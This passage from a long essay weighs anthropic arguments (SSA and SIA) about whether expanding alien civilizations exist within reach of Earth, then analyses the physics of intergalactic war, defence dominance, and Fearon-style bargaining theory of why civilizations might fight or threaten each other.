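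If long-lived planets are habitable, the hard-steps power law implies that nearly all civilizations would arise on them, far in the future. Under SSA, it would then be very surprising to find ourselves on a short-lived planet around a Sun-like star so early in cosmic history. Either long-lived planets are not habitable, or something stops civilizations from arising on them later. Hanson and colleagues prefer the second explanation and propose that grabby civilizations prevent later ones from arising. Cook's priors give the first explanation substantial probability, and SSA favors it.

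The update very strongly favors the view that planets around red dwarfs are uninhabitable. In one variant, Cook's prior gave only a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. After the update, that chance was 55%, and the chance that we are alone was still about 58%. When he used the flatter priors and ruled out any limit on habitability below 30 billion years, the chance that we are alone was 59% with the stronger observation and 40% with the weaker. Cook concludes that anyone certain that red dwarf planets can support advanced life should expect grabby civilizations within reach. Given the 59% result, this also seems to depend on how confident one is that no other civilization is visible.

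A commenter on the forum copy of the Center on Long-Term Risk report raised another doubt. If planets around long-lived stars have smaller populations, or creatures with slower metabolisms, they account for fewer observers than we would expect from the number of such planets. Humanity's early appearance would then be less surprising, and the SSA argument for aliens would be weaker.

### Whether Hanson's result fails to replicate

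Hanson and colleagues treated humanity's place in the order of civilizations' starting dates as random, which amounts to using the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with young civilizations as the reference class. Cook used the same reference class but reached the opposite conclusion, and wrote that he had failed to replicate their finding that grabby civilizations exist in our future.

Cook also thought the argument was inconsistent. To estimate the number of hard steps, Hanson and colleagues compared Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, which Cook agreed points to roughly three to eight. To show that we are early, they compared humanity with all advanced life, including life on planets that last thousands of times longer. Cook argued that anyone who uses the wider comparison throughout should also revise the number of steps. In his example, half the planets last 5 billion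 years and half last 100 billion. Our appearance on a short-lived planet after 4.5 billion years then favours one hard step over two by about ten to one, because each extra step makes it more likely that life would have arisen on a long-lived planet instead. With only one step, our date is less surprising, so there is less need for grabby civilizations to explain it.

*Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* (Hanson 2022) replied that the critique repeats Hanson's own point that, without a deadline, the evidence implies either that there are few hard steps or that no planet lasts very long. Hanson and his co-authors had admitted that both were possible explanations, and offered grabby civilizations as a third. Cook's example has no deadline, so it can't show that many steps and long-lived planets are incompatible when a deadline exists.

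The full model includes a deadline, but Hanson complained that its priors determine the result in advance. The median number of hard steps is 0, 1 or 3 depending on the prior, and the median limit on habitability is about 10 billion years, although the median planet lasts around 5,000 billion years. He noted that the variant with a much higher limit puts about 60% of the final probability on universes with less than one grabby civilization per observable-universe volume, which is far too few to set a deadline. He accepted that the evidence somewhat favours short-lived planets even with a deadline, since there are fewer kinds of planet on which we might have appeared, but called this effect weak.

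Hanson is right that a deadline removes most of the reason to infer that habitable planets are short-lived. His complaint about priors is less convincing against Cook's flatter ones, which still favour our being alone even though they allow up to 30 hard steps and planets that last 20 trillion years. They disagree about how probable each explanation of our early date was beforehand, not about the arithmetic. Astronomers may eventually be able to settle part of this by finding out whether planets around red dwarfs are habitable. Until then, our early date is some evidence for grabby civilizations under SSA, but it doesn't establish that any exist.

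### What SIA does to our own prospects

Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) can be nearly certain that neighbouring civilizations exist, but SIA also weakens another part of the argument. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) uses SIA to estimate q, the chance that a civilization like ours goes on to expand, and v, the top practical speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed.

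In their model, civilizations like ours appear in empty space at a rate γ. The number that exist at our date in space nobody has taken is proportional to

γ × e^(−γ q v³ s),

where s is a constant that summarizes how the universe has developed so far. The exponential is the fraction of space still empty. Since nobody knows γ even roughly, Olson and Ord give equal prior weight to every order of magnitude, which makes the prior proportional to 1/γ. This cancels the γ in front. Adding up what remains over all values of γ gives 1/(q v³ s). SIA therefore tells us to divide our prior for q by q and our prior for v by v³, and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

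Someone who thinks the share of civilizations like ours that expand, q, is equally likely to be 1% or 50% would put humanity's own chance of expanding at about 25%. After updating with SIA, they would consider the lower figure 50 times more probable than the higher one and put humanity's chance at about 2%. SIA favours a low q because young civilizations can then be common without expanding ones taking all the room. Olson and Ord split q into separate steps, such as surviving until the technology is ready and then choosing to use it, and found that SIA makes us more pessimistic about every one. They conclude that it raises the estimated risk of human extinction. By contrast, Sandberg and colleagues, who don't use SIA, calculate that the empty sky mostly lowers the estimated chance that life begins and is very weak evidence about how long civilizations last.

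The effect on speed is even stronger. If we initially think expansion speeds of 0.1c and 0.9c are equally likely, the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes us 99.9% confident of 0.1c. Failing to find anyone weakens this conclusion, because slow expanders would have to be numerous and we should see their territory. If a perfect search found nobody, our estimate of the speed, v, would return to what it was before we used SIA. No search would change our estimate of q, which would return to its earlier value only after a successful launch, when it would be of little use.

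Olson and Ord treat the speed result as a test. If fast interstellar probes prove surprisingly hard to build, that supports SIA, and if they prove easy, that counts against both SIA and the pessimism about survival. Their example is Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny craft to nearby stars at 0.2c. The test also depends on how complete existing searches of the sky are, which they leave open. A fairly complete search would remove most of the prediction.

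Their formula also implies that, under SIA and before any search, the fraction of space still empty is equally likely to be anything from zero to one, so on average half is already taken. If a perfect search had found nobody and civilizations expanded at 0.8c, the average share taken would be about a third. SIA thus provides the kind of bias that Kipping acknowledged could make a half-full universe unsurprising.

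The first two premises in the chain are therefore not independent under SIA. The universe that best fits Cook's SIA calculation has thousands of grabby civilizations, but only 2.5% of civilizations like ours become grabby. It would be a mistake to multiply the near-certainty about neighbours that comes from SIA by an optimistic chance of expansion that ignores SIA.

### Acting as if there were neighbours

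Some people, including Cook, prefer to ask which world they should act as if they were in, rather than assign probabilities in this way. A *wager* is a decision to act as if a certain world were real because one's choices matter more there, whatever its probability. This approach relies on decision theories in which one's choice determines what all exact copies of oneself do, because anyone with the same evidence and reasoning will choose the same thing. A world with more copies of us then deserves more weight, since each choice has an effect in more places.

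Cook weights each world by its prior probability, by the number of copies of us in civilizations that go on to expand, and by how much each copy's choices matter. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of wellbeing, thinks choices matter in proportion to the space that Earth's descendants will hold. An average utilitarian, who wants the highest wellbeing per individual, thinks choices matter in proportion to those descendants' share of all occupied space.

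The two imaginary worlds show why this makes such a difference. If every civilization expands, each one ends up with 10 units of space in the sparse world but only 2 in the crowded one, because neighbours block its expansion. The five civilizations like ours in the sparse world hold 50 units in total, and the 100 like ours in the crowded world hold 200, so a total utilitarian should give the crowded world four times the weight. But the 50 units are half of all the occupied space in the sparse world, while the 200 are only a tenth of it in the crowded one, so an average utilitarian should give the sparse world five times the weight.

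In Cook's full model, total utilitarians should act as if the chance that we are alone were 0.2%, and average utilitarians as if it were between 70% and 94%. Total utilitarians would still bet on fewer neighbours than SIA suggests, roughly 40 in a volume the size of the affectable universe, because crowding reduces what each civilization can do. When Cook assumed that trade with neighbours would be very profitable, he found that average utilitarians should instead bet on having neighbours, because more is at stake in worlds with neighbours. He also sketched a model in which neighbours fight. In that model, if war is likely enough, even total utilitarians should bet on being alone.

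People who want to prepare for contact have a simpler reason to act as if neighbouring civilizations exist, which is that their preparations make no difference if there are none. This doesn't make neighbours more probable. The benefit of preparing still has to be discounted by the chance that nobody is there, and compared with other uses of the same effort.

### Neighbours that hide

All these calculations assume that the sky looks empty because no civilization has reached the parts we can see. Hanson and colleagues assume that expansion is visible, which rules out the "zoo" hypothesis that aliens are nearby but leave us alone.

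*Silent cosmic rulers* (Vinding, 2024) describes expanding civilizations of roughly this kind. They spread widely without visible works and let life evolve inside their territory, but stop any new civilization from becoming a rival. Vinding suggests that keeping a low profile everywhere could help a civilization that covers many galaxies stay united. Such a civilization might also want to study young civilizations without disturbing them. Hiding could also be a precaution against neighbours whose intentions are unknown, or a stable arrangement that avoids war among several powers.

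One objection is that a faction could defect and build something visible. Vinding replies that a far larger majority could contain it. He adds that if the first civilization in a region were quiet, it could impose its policy on everyone within a billion light years. Another objection is that capturing most of a star's energy produces waste heat that others can see, so a quiet civilization might have to use less energy, expand more slowly and fall behind louder ones. Vinding doubts that energy would limit the speed of expansion, since both kinds might reach the physical maximum.

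Vinding also argues that SIA favours hidden expanders. They let civilizations like ours go on arising in their territory, while grabby expanders prevent it, so a universe with more hidden expanders has more observers like us. SIA therefore favours such a universe over a grabby one, and far more strongly over one where civilizations are too rare to meet. Even in a universe with both kinds of expander, most observers like us would live in territory held by hidden ones. This gives someone who uses SIA a good reason to doubt the grabby-aliens model, but the argument has all the problems of SIA. It would also favour almost any hypothesis in which powerful aliens are present and have so far been harmless to us, even if little else supports it. Vinding calls the idea a conjecture, and uses a 10% prior for it, given that aliens expand, as an example of a probability too high to ignore.

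Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković offered an older explanation for why we don't see advanced civilizations. They suggested that these civilizations are mostly inactive because they are waiting for the universe to cool, when the same energy would allow up to 10^30 times as much computation. In *Hidden universal expansion*, a post announcing the idea, one of its proponents conceded that even inactive civilizations should have machines gathering gas between galaxies and keeping stars from drifting away, and that we might expect to see the results.

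Sergey Ivliev's *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* draws the opposite conclusion from quiet expansion. He thinks that a civilization whose machines can build and repair things in space on their own could send probes to other stars using very little of its resources. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed needs about 4.5 × 10^13 joules, which a square kilometre of solar panels near Earth's orbit could collect in hours. Such probes could spread across the galaxy in about ten million years, less than 0.1% of its age. Ivliev argues that even if most civilizations chose not to send any, a few would, for backups or out of scientific curiosity. Since nobody has found an alien object in the Solar System, he concludes that no old civilization of this kind arose in the part of the galaxy from which it could have reached us.

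This hypothesis rests on rough estimates and on the absence of objects that people have hardly looked for. Ivliev acknowledges that probes may be present but too small or inactive for us to notice. His argument also concerns only our galaxy, so hidden expanders hundreds of millions of light years away could exist even if he is right.

Hidden neighbours could meet us sooner, and with far more territory than ours, than neighbours that started expanding when we did. In the grabby-aliens model, the empty sky rules out any neighbour that has been expanding long enough for its light to reach us. Suppose that a civilization a billion light years away started 1.2 billion years ago and has been spreading at 0.8c. If it were grabby, people on Earth could have watched it for 200 million years. If it hides, we would have no warning, though its frontier is only 40 million light years away. If our own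 ships left today at the same speed, the frontiers would touch in 25 million years, compared with 625 million for two civilizations the same distance apart that started together. At contact, our territory would reach 20 million light years from home and theirs 980 million, so theirs would have about 118,000 times the volume.

If we already live in the territory of an older, hidden civilization, as Vinding thinks possible, there might be no frontier to fight over. That civilization would decide whether to let Earth's descendants leave. This could still lead to threats or great suffering, but the two sides would be far from equal in strength, and Earth might never become an expanding civilization.

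### What the premise supports

SIA makes it almost certain that other expanding civilizations exist in the observable universe. SSA with young civilizations as the reference class gives a probability between 8% and 36% on Cook's main priors, and between 41% and 60% if we assume that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years. Many of these civilizations could be too far away to meet. Two civilizations that both start today and expand at 0.8c can meet only if they begin less than about 26 billion light years apart, and only 18% of the observable universe is that close to us. If there were just one other civilization, it would most likely be out of reach, though an earlier start would make a meeting more likely. If there were thousands, some would almost certainly be within reach.

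There is no standard way to combine the rules. Someone who gives SIA and SSA equal credence and uses Cook's balanced prior would put the chance that other expanding civilizations exist within reach at about 57%. With 10% credence in SIA, the figure would be about 23%. Hidden expanders might raise these figures, but nobody has a good way to estimate by how much. The evidence supports anything from about 10% to near certainty, and a reader with no firm view on how to reason from our own existence could reasonably settle between 25% and 50%.

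## Whether war between galaxies would pay

Two neighboring civilizations could each want the other's galaxies but leave them alone if conquest would use up more resources than it gained. The AI researcher Beren Millidge worked through the physics of such a conquest in a November 2025 essay, and Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours presented the argument in a 2026 video. Both conclude that war between galaxies is *defence-dominant*, meaning that an attacker needs far more resources to take territory than the defender needs to hold it.

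They imagine two civilizations that each control one galaxy, use the energy of all its stars, and have nothing useful left to invent. Nothing travels faster than light. The galaxies are neighbours, like the Milky Way and Andromeda, which favours the attacker because distance makes every form of attack harder.

Defence dominance makes conquest unprofitable only if the defender spends enough. Suppose an attacker has to spend 100 units of energy to overcome each unit that the defender spends. The attacker then loses more than it gains if the defender spends more than 1% of what its territory is worth. If attack and defence took equal energy, the defender would have to spend as much as the whole territory was worth. A much larger attacker could still conquer the territory, but at a net loss. Nobody has a good estimate of the real ratio, and it differs from weapon to weapon.

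### Lasers and moving targets

A laser gives no warning, because the first light to reach the target is the attack itself. Wiblin estimates that a civilization able to fire lasers from huge numbers of stars in unison could put 10^35 watts on a planet-sized target in the next galaxy. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, which such a beam would deliver in about a thousandth of a second. (Wiblin's "few microseconds" doesn't follow from his own figures.)

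Light spreads as it travels, so the emitter would have to be very large. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique of Millidge's essay, argues that emitters 1,000 kilometres wide would be far too small and puts the necessary width at 10^14 to 10^15 metres. The objection is right, but its figure is too large. The radius of the spot is about 1.22λL/D, where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the emitter. For infrared light with a wavelength of a millionth of a metre, an Earth-sized spot in Andromeda needs an emitter about 4.5 million kilometres wide, or twelve times the distance to the Moon. A swarm of small lasers could act together as one emitter of that width, so a civilization that can enclose stars could probably build it.

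Aiming is a more serious problem. An attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so its information about a target is five million years old when the beam hits. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit anyway. But a habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second, a thirtieth of the speed at which Earth orbits the Sun, could be anywhere within about 17 light years of its expected position. A beam wide enough to cover that area would deliver 1.3 watts per square metre, a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An attacker using a narrow beam would have to search about 6 × 10^20 Earth-sized spots.

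The habitat has to move that fast. If it drifted at only a metre per second, the attacker could illuminate the entire area at about a thousand times the strength of sunlight on Earth, which few structures would survive.

Wiblin therefore recommends that a defender take the hydrogen out of its stars and divide it among billions of mobile habitats on random orbits, each with enough fuel for billions of years. This wastes some energy compared with collecting starlight. The defender also has to do this before any dispute arises, because a civilization that waits for the first beam will lose everything it has built around its stars. So even peaceful civilizations would spend resources on defence, unless they were willing to risk an attack by their neighbours.

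### Projectiles

An attacker can solve the aiming problem by sending a solid projectile that steers. During the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, the projectile can survey the target galaxy, choose a habitat, and follow it with small thrusters. It needs no explosive, because at 0.9c each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT.

A projectile travels slower than the light from its launch, so defenders could have time to prepare. A projectile launched from Andromeda at 0.9c would take 2.78 million years to reach the Milky Way, while light from the launch would take 2.5 million. Defenders who noticed the launch would have about 280,000 years to prepare. If they noticed the projectile only once it was inside their galaxy, they would still have decades or centuries.

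Defenders can also deflect or blind a projectile instead of destroying it. A laser can push it off course by boiling material off its surface, or burn out its sensors. Space is so empty that a projectile pushed slightly off course will almost certainly never hit anything. The critique disputes that deflection takes little energy. It considers a billion-kilogram projectile one light-hour away, moving at 0.9c towards a target 100 kilometres across. The defender has about 4,000 seconds to give the projectile a sideways speed of 25 metres per second, which the critique estimates would take 10^20 joules. Launching the projectile took about 10^26 joules, so even on the critique's figures, the attacker uses a million times as much energy as the defender.

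Most of the resources for defence would probably go to finding and tracking targets. An attacker could split each projectile into thousands of fragments shortly before arrival and time many waves to land together. The fragments would weigh no more in total, so pushing them aside would take about the same energy, but the defender would have to track and hit thousands of objects instead of one. Wiblin suggests placing sensors far outside the galaxy and clouds of dust along the likely approaches. The dust would slow the projectiles and make them glow. Defenders would also need many spare sensors and lasers, because the first waves would target them.

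### The cost of stopping

Lasers and projectiles can destroy a territory, but taking it requires landing there. A passage of Millidge's essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) argues that this is hard because nobody at the destination will help an invader slow down. Lasers at home can accelerate the ship, but it has to carry its own fuel for braking, and that fuel has to be accelerated too.

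The relativistic rocket equation gives the cost. For a ship arriving at a fraction β of light speed, with exhaust that leaves it at a fraction w of light speed,

mass before braking ÷ mass landed = ((1 + β) / (1 − β))^(1/(2w)).

At 0.9c the fraction in brackets is 1.9/0.1 = 19. With exhaust at light speed, w is 1 and the ratio is the square root of 19, or about 4.4. With exhaust at 0.1c, the ratio is 19^5, or about 2.5 million.

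| Arrival speed | Ratio with light-speed exhaust | Ratio with exhaust at 0.1c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.5c | 1.7 | 243 |
| 0.8c | 3 | 59,000 |
| 0.9c | 4.4 | 2.5 million |
| 0.99c | 14 | 310 billion |

Light-speed exhaust would require turning fuel completely into light, for example by combining matter with antimatter, and sending all of that light forwards. Exhaust at 0.1c is close to the limit for hydrogen fusion, which would be about 0.12c if all the energy went into the exhaust.

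These ratios barely affect peaceful expansion. To land a one-tonne seed at 0.9c with the slower exhaust, a civilization has to launch 2.5 million tonnes, the mass of a rock about 120 metres across. The seed can then build everything else from local material. An invader needs much more than a seed, because defenders already control the local material and would attack anything that started to grow. To land an army with the mass of Earth, the invader would have to launch seven times the mass of the Sun.

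The critique points out that a ship could brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas between galaxies. This removes the multiplier of millions, but Millidge notes that the drag would make the ship glow in every direction. A ship braking with rockets is no easier to hide, because it must point its exhaust at its target, and Wiblin expects the braking to last thousands of years. An invader could also save fuel by travelling slowly. At 0.1c, braking with the slower exhaust needs a mass ratio of only 2.7, but the journey from Andromeda takes 25 million years.

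An invading army would be millions of light years from its supplies, while the defender's factories would be nearby. Wiblin therefore expects invasion only late in a war, after bombardment has ruined the defences. The attacker's best chance would be to slip in a few self-copying machines that could build weapons inside the galaxy, where a laser would take at most about 100,000 years to reach its target instead of millions. Defenders would have to find nearly all of these machines.

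### Hanson's nightmare

Hanson is less confident that defenders would be safe. In his post *An Alien War Nightmare*, he agrees that long-range beams are useless against targets that move unpredictably, and infers that whoever has more military resources nearby will win each local fight. If civilizations cooperate better internally than with their neighbours, both sides will expect trouble at the border and send resources there in advance.

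Hanson thinks that moving large amounts of material faster than about 2% of light speed may take a prohibitive amount of energy, unless the receiving end can recover the energy used to accelerate it. If one side taxes its interior more heavily and moves material faster, it will eventually have far more at the border than its neighbour. If defence has only a modest advantage, the stronger side can then start taking territory, and the weaker side may flee or surrender without a fight. Hanson suggests that an advance at around 2% of light speed might take over a neighbour completely in the 100 billion years or so before the expansion of space separates the galaxy clusters.

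He worries mostly about the fear of this outcome. Civilizations would have to decide how much to prepare long before they knew anything about their neighbours, so many might spend enormous resources on armies to defend borders they had not yet reached. If two well-prepared civilizations met, most of those resources would be wasted. Where three territories meet, two sides could also ally against the third.

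Hanson lists five conditions for the nightmare:

- Civilizations plan as wholes for the very long term.
- They can move military resources quickly and cheaply, but can't easily turn them back to civilian use.
- Defence has only a small advantage.
- Governments are strong enough to tax the interior and send the proceeds to the border.
- Governments are too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering.

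Millidge mainly argues against the third condition. The second is more plausible than the rocket equation suggests, because a civilization can build lasers on its own side of the border to slow down arriving shipments, while an invader has to carry its own means of slowing down. But these lasers help both sides, and they don't get an army across the last few million light years into a defended galaxy.

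The speed of the advance is also a problem for Hanson's argument. Since space is expanding, an army that always moves at 2% of light speed relative to the galaxies around it can never cover more than 2% of the distance light can. The affectable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light years, so the army's limit is 330 million light years. A flat front advancing from one side would take about four-fifths of the smallest territory in the grabby-aliens range (230 million light years in radius) but only about 3% of the largest (1.5 billion). Large civilizations therefore have little reason to treat a slow advance as a threat to their existence.

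A commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post doubted that anyone could organize such an advance. Two huge territories touch at new places faster than news can travel between those places, so every meeting is a first contact for the people involved.

These objections are weaker against Hanson's point about waste. Wiblin expects civilizations to waste little because a mature one is so hard to dislodge. But a civilization that hasn't met any others doesn't know how large the defender's advantage is. If it thinks an attacker may need to spend only twice as much as the defender, it has to spend half the value of its territory on defence to make conquest unprofitable. The defender's advantage therefore saves much less if nobody has confirmed it than if everyone knows about it.

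### Destroying instead of conquering

The case for peace is weaker if the attacker doesn't want the territory. Another reader at Overcoming Bias compared two mature civilizations to mould on two oranges. Neither mould would gain anything by invading the other orange, because it is already mouldy. The reader thought one side could still ruin the other's border systems by pelting them with small black holes. The attacker would gain only a strip of dead space and perhaps a reputation.

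A few milliseconds of laser light per planet would be enough to destroy a civilization that hasn't dispersed. Destroying a dispersed one would take millions of years of bombardment, and the attacker wouldn't see the results of its first shots for five million years. Wiblin regards an attacker that values the other side's destruction for its own sake as the main exception to his argument. He adds that such a war would be visible across the universe and might bring in others, and that an attacker with a definite goal could probably achieve it with fewer resources by negotiating. Help might come too late, though, because a neighbour 100 million light years away would take at least 100 million years to notice the war and at least another 100 million to reach it.

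A small group might also be able to destroy far more than it could hold. Hanson has discussed an example from the novelist Charles Stross, in which one civilization sends out a single self-copying probe that builds lasers and attacks any planet with signs of technology. This would sterilize a whole galaxy. Hanson replied that some probes would eventually switch to growing as fast as possible and outcompete the rest. That gives reason to doubt that the galaxy would stay sterile, but the probes could still destroy the civilizations they reached before then.

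A more general argument is that interstellar settlement is itself dangerous. If some technology let one group wreck a galaxy, and each of the 100 billion star systems in a settled galaxy had a one in 10^15 chance of using it in any year, it would be used once every 10,000 years on average. Distance protects a civilization from its neighbours' armies, but Torres argued that it also stops any government from keeping order.

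This argument is weakest in assuming that such a technology is possible. Prepared defenders could hunt self-copying machines. Physicists have discussed whether empty space could collapse into a lower-energy state, in a wave that spreads at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it passes. No defense would work against such a wave, but nobody knows how to start one, and collisions between cosmic rays have reached much higher energies than any accelerator without starting one. If it were possible, the galaxy would end suddenly, with much less suffering than in a war that lasts for millions of years.

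### Hostile messages

Hacking the defender by message avoids every obstacle described so far. A message travels at light speed, doesn't have to brake, takes few resources to send and, if it works, lets the attacker use the defender's own factories. The reader who made the comparison with mould worried that a hack could spread through a civilization faster than the warning to fix the flaw. A warning sent at the moment of infection can at best arrive together with the hack. In principle, an attacker could take territory undamaged this way at almost the speed of light, so even conquest might be worthwhile.

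However, the hack needs a machine that will run it. In *What do you think of the Dark Forest theory?*, a forum discussion of the idea that civilizations hide from each other out of fear, one participant suggested that aliens might send a young civilization the plans for nuclear weapons in the hope that it would destroy itself. The participant doubted that they could send a working AI, because code has to fit the hardware that runs it. Because of the aiming delay, a sender in Andromeda would be writing for machines as they were five million years before the message arrived, and it couldn't observe their software by telescope. If the defender's receivers record messages without running them, the attacker has to persuade someone to build or run what it sends.

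Hanson thinks that mature civilizations would be nearly immune to such messages, and doubts that advanced civilizations often conquer less advanced ones this way. He gives little argument for either view. A defender would benefit greatly from being able to check all its software for flaws, and a civilization with millions of years to prepare might manage it. But the checks would have to work on every machine that receives signals from outside, and a single failure could do far more damage than a failure to stop projectiles.

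### Where an attacker might still gain

The critique of Millidge's essay calls his result circular because he assumes that the two sides are equally advanced. That is too harsh, since distance and braking would hinder a stronger attacker too. But the assumption matters, as Ćirković's exception for a huge technological imbalance suggests. An attacker with better sensors, faster exhaust or unknown physics could overturn any of these calculations, in either direction. Known physics is the best available guide, but people have known about relativity for little more than a century, and these civilizations would be millions of years old.

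Even between equals, the defender's advantage is smallest at the frontier, where galaxies were settled most recently. With Olson's delay of ten million years between settling a galaxy and transforming it, a frontier moving at 0.8c has unfinished galaxies up to about eight million light years behind its edge. This vulnerable layer makes up about 10% of the volume of the smallest territories in the grabby-aliens range and under 2% of the largest. Some galaxies there may also contain settlers from both sides, who would fight across thousands of light years instead of millions. Wiblin describes settlement as a brief land grab in which whoever takes a galaxy first usually keeps it. Any wars of conquest would most likely happen then, over galaxies whose ownership was still undecided.

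Conquest between prepared equals, deep inside either one's territory, would almost certainly lose more than it gained, so a civilization that only wanted resources would have no reason to try. But a civilization might attack for other reasons. Gwern's essay *Colder Wars* argues that deterrence fails in space and that pre-emptive strikes are nearly certain. If so, fear would be enough of a motive. A civilization could also threaten to destroy what it could never take. The victim would have reason to give in if meeting the demand would harm it less than the attack, and the threatener would bear the losses of attacking only if the victim refused.

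## Why civilizations might fight or threaten anyway

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war. If both sides know this, both should prefer some settlement to fighting, so an explanation of war has to show why they don't reach one. It isn't enough to point out that no higher authority keeps the peace, or that each side hopes to win.

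Suppose two civilizations dispute a border region worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would cost each side 15. Fighting is then worth 50 − 15 = 35 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between 35 and 65. These splits make up the *bargaining range*. In general, if side A wins with probability p, and the costs of war are c_A and c_B as shares of what is at stake, both sides prefer a deal that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is c_A + c_B, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

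This result assumes that neither side likes to gamble. A civilization with a project that needs the whole region might value half of it at only a quarter of the whole. If both sides valued the region in proportion to the square of their share, each would need more than 59 of the 100 to prefer peace, and no split could satisfy both. They could still toss a coin for the region, which is worth 50 to each, compared with 35 for war, but this only helps if the loser then leaves.

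### Hidden strength and hidden resolve

The deal can disappear if one side is too confident. Suppose one civilization privately puts its chance of winning at 85%, while its neighbour still thinks each side has a 50% chance. The first demands at least 85 − 15 = 70 and the second at least 50 − 15 = 35, but there is only 100 to share. With these losses from fighting, a deal exists only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 130%.

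Fearon thinks overconfidence is only part of an explanation. Rational opponents with the same information should agree on the odds, so something must stop them from sharing what they know. He argues that each side gains by misleading the other. A weak side wants to look strong, and a strong side may want to hide the weapon or plan that makes it strong. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan would have helped them defeat it.

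Even two sides that agree about the odds can end up fighting, because neither knows how much the other is willing to suffer to get its way. In the example, suppose A makes a final offer without knowing whether the harm of war to B would be 5 or 35, each equally likely. B would accept a demand for 55 in either case, but a demand for 85 only if the harm is 35. The larger demand gives A 85 half the time and a war worth 35 the other half. That averages 60, so A does better by demanding 85 and accepting an even chance of war. B can't prevent this by announcing that the harm is 5, because it would say the same if the harm were 35. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined side would avoid, such as moving forces to the border, and this can itself make war more likely.

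Civilizations of separate origin might have fewer secrets about weapons than human states do. If both have learned all the useful physics, neither has a surprise invention, and each can watch the other's past growth from its frontier. But a dispersed civilization's moving habitats are hard to count from outside. Since nobody would have fought an intergalactic war before, two sides with the same data could still forecast one differently. Neither side could learn by telescope how much loss the other would accept, and they would have no earlier disputes to judge from.

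### Promises that nobody enforces

Fearon's other main explanation applies even when neither side has secrets. He describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Between states, this happens when striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. In the example, those costs total 30. If whoever struck first won 70% of the time, the other side would win only 30%. The difference would be 40, so under any split at least one side would gain by attacking.

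Defenders probably have the advantage between galaxies. If an attacker won only 20% of the time, neither side would gain by attacking as long as each held at least 5 of the 100. The gunslingers' problem would mainly affect civilizations that had not yet spread beyond their stars.

Shifts in power cause a related problem. A side that expects to weaken may attack now because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. In Fearon's model, a declining side should attack if

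δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are its rival's chances of winning now and in all later periods, δ is how much the next period counts relative to the present one, and c is the cost of war, measured in periods' worth of the whole region. Suppose war costs 15% of the region's entire future value and the odds are even now. With δ at 0.9, the declining side should attack if its rival's chance will rise above about 57%. With δ at 0.99, a rise to 51% is enough. The rival can offer the whole region for the current period, but that concession is tiny to a civilization that cares about the distant future.

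Powell (2006) likewise traces wars to large, rapid shifts in power. Such shifts should be rare between civilizations that have stopped inventing things, except near the frontier. A side that has just settled its border galaxies will be much stronger there once it has built them up, and its neighbour may prefer to fight before then. Fearon notes that a rising side can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of the source of its new strength.

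Territory can itself be a source of strength. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A border galaxy would be a much greater concession because it would give the neighbour a forward base, so a civilization might refuse to trade one even if it cared little about the galaxy itself. Fearon thinks small transfers avoid this problem if no single one changes the odds of winning a war very much. Two civilizations could exchange stars instead of galaxies, but each would have to trust the other to send the next one. In his talk *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, Sandberg also considered deals harder when the two sides can't act at the same time.

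Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as a throne claimed by two princes. Fearon accepts this as a possible cause of war but finds it weaker than his other explanations, because rivals can usually compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. Powell goes further, arguing that a bargaining range exists even when the prize can't be split. Space is easy to divide, but conflicts over values may be harder to settle if one civilization can't tolerate what another does inside its own borders. Even then, each could compensate the other for doing less of it, if both could check that the other complied.

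The university lecture *The Causes of War* adds the costs of peace to this list. Suppose guarding the border costs each side 20 over its lifetime, and the winner of a war would no longer need a guard. An even split is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each side, compared with 35 for fighting. Fighting might also be worth more than peace to two civilizations that had armed heavily out of fear, as Hanson imagines, unless each could confirm that the other had disarmed.

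### What counts as a threat

A *threat* is a conditional promise to do harm that the threatener would not otherwise do, made to obtain a concession. Suppose A can do something that B would count as a loss of 40 and A as a loss of 5. A demands 30 for not doing it. If B believes A, B is better off conceding, and A gains 30 without losing the 5.

If B refuses, A has no reason to carry out the harm, because A would lose 5 and gain nothing. The threat therefore works only if A can convince B that it has bound itself in advance. B does better by giving in if it thinks A is more than 75% likely to carry out the harm. A gains on average from making a binding threat if B gives in more than one time in seven, so A can gain on average even if most of its threats fail. Each failure leaves the two sides 45 worse off in total than if nobody had made a threat.

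Either side can refuse a trade and be no worse off than before, unlike the target of a threat made to win a concession. Deterrence threatens harm only to stop the other side from attacking, and asks for no concession. Punishment is harm done in response to something that has already happened, so it can't win a concession from its victim, though it may discourage others.

Ordinary bargaining over territory can turn into extortion. In the border example, fighting is worth 35, so a civilization that says it will fight if it gets less than 35 is only reporting what it would do anyway. If it says it will fight unless it gets 60, it is making a threat, because it would be better off accepting 40 than fighting.

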